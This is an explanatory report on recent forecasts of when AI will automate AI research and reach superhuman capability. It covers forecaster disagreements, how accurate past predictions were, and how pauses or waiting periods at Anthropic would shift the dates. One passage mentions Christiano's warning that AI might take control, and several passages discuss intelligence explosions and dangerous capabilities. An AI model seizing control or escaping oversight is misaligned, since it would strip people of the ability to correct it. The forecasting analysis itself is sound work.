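OpenAI's date is a goal, which a company may set partly to motivate its staff or impress investors, so it isn't necessarily the company's median forecast.

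The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Besides filtering their growth model, Lifland and colleagues tried several simpler methods. They got late 2027 by extrapolating from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads, mid-2028 from staff reports of how much researchers have sped up, and July or September 2027 from AI's recent progress in research taste.

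METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Cotra, responding to the same assessment, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. These forecasts are therefore not independent, and an error in METR's work would affect them all. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI accounted for 80% of that smaller gain, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which would have surprised very few people.

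Mowshowitz thinks people are updating their forecasts in the right direction, but that some are overreacting and many are only now accepting what AI companies had been saying for months.

### Different events and different expectations

How much a forecast depends on the definition of the event is easiest to see when one person forecasts several events. In August, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, and he gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, a gap of about a year. The gap is much larger when one of the events includes physical work. Cotra put parity in research about four years away and a self-sufficient supply chain up to ten years away.

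Forecasts of the same event can differ widely. In August, Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland worked together and used the same model to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, yet their medians were more than two years apart. They disagreed even more about how late it might come. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. Cotra and Lee are even further apart on the supply chain, since Lee's median is 50 years away.

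Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about an intelligence explosion that produces AI more capable than any human expert. Erdil says the main difference is how strongly they believe that AI can greatly improve itself with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Suppose two forecasters both gave a 75% chance that AI takes over AI research before 2029, but one gave a 75% chance that an explosion would follow and the other gave 25%. Their overall estimates for an explosion would be 56% and 19%. They could therefore agree completely about when AI will automate research and still be about as far apart as Kokotajlo and Erdil. Seeing how quickly AI takes over research would not settle such a disagreement, but seeing what happens afterwards would.

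People also confuse the most likely year with the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over its own development in 2027. That was the single most likely year for AGI, but the forecasters' medians were later. Suppose the chance of arrival is 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 9% in 2030, and less each year after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance by the end of 2030 is only 48%, so the median falls in 2031. Several newspapers later made a similar mistake by comparing the scenario's most likely year with the output of the AI Futures Project's newer model, which made the forecasters seem to have changed their minds more than they had.

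Mowshowitz lists six things that people may mean by "timelines", ranging from AI gaining some ability to everyone on Earth dying. Christiano warns about AI taking control, which might happen before AI has automated most jobs, or might never happen even if AI automates all of them.

### How the recent forecasts have done

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Todd found that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months generally took six to 18 months.

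| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
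| SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test (*AI 2027*) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| An AI company worth $500 billion (*AI 2027*) | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Todd gives two reasons for the slow forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how test scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores almost nothing may be only a few doublings from doing well.

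Cotra's forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week, or close to 40 hours, so the original median was too low, but the revised forecast may be too high. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in November.

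Greenblatt's forecasts have been both too low and too high. For 2026, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, well below what METR's assessment implies. A year earlier, Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

The predictions in *AI 2027* have mostly been slightly too early. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace, a figure later revised to 75%. At 75% of the expected pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. A review in August put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it counted.

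Some of the scenario's predictions came true early. It expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI had been speeding up research much less than the scenario predicted, but if METR is right, the speed-up is now larger than predicted and five months ahead of the scenario. Other predictions failed. The AI Futures Project thinks its biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey it chose as a measure. As far as the group knows, the Chinese government also has not merged the country's AI projects into one.

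Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. AI's test scores rose while the economy changed slowly, so it would have been wrong to infer slow AI progress from the economy or to predict rapid economic change from the scores.

### How much a deliberate delay changes the date

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as they technically could. Companies may choose to go slower, and governments may require them to. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

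Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a six-week pause before an Anthropic training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the model behind this estimate probably understates the delay slightly. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the training run can start with six more weeks of improvements and make up most of the lost time.

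A waiting period has a larger effect. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop better ones, and Amodei wants a law that would require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Waiting slows the feedback loop itself, because researchers always have to work with an older model. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
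|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the acceleration | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The later milestone is delayed more, probably because AI does more of the research by then and each wait holds back more progress. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. A company that could avoid the wait by making many small upgrades would lose less time.

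These delays are short compared with the disagreements between forecasters. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August medians for an Automated Coder differ by more than two years, while even the longest waiting period in the table postpones office automation by less than six months. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which America could not manage alone because its lead over China is much shorter. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing down research.

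An agreement like that would change the date far more than any plausible correction to a forecaster's doubling time. It would also make the November forecasts impossible to score, because if AI had not taken over AI research by the end of 2027, no one could tell whether the forecasters had been wrong about the technology or people had decided to wait.
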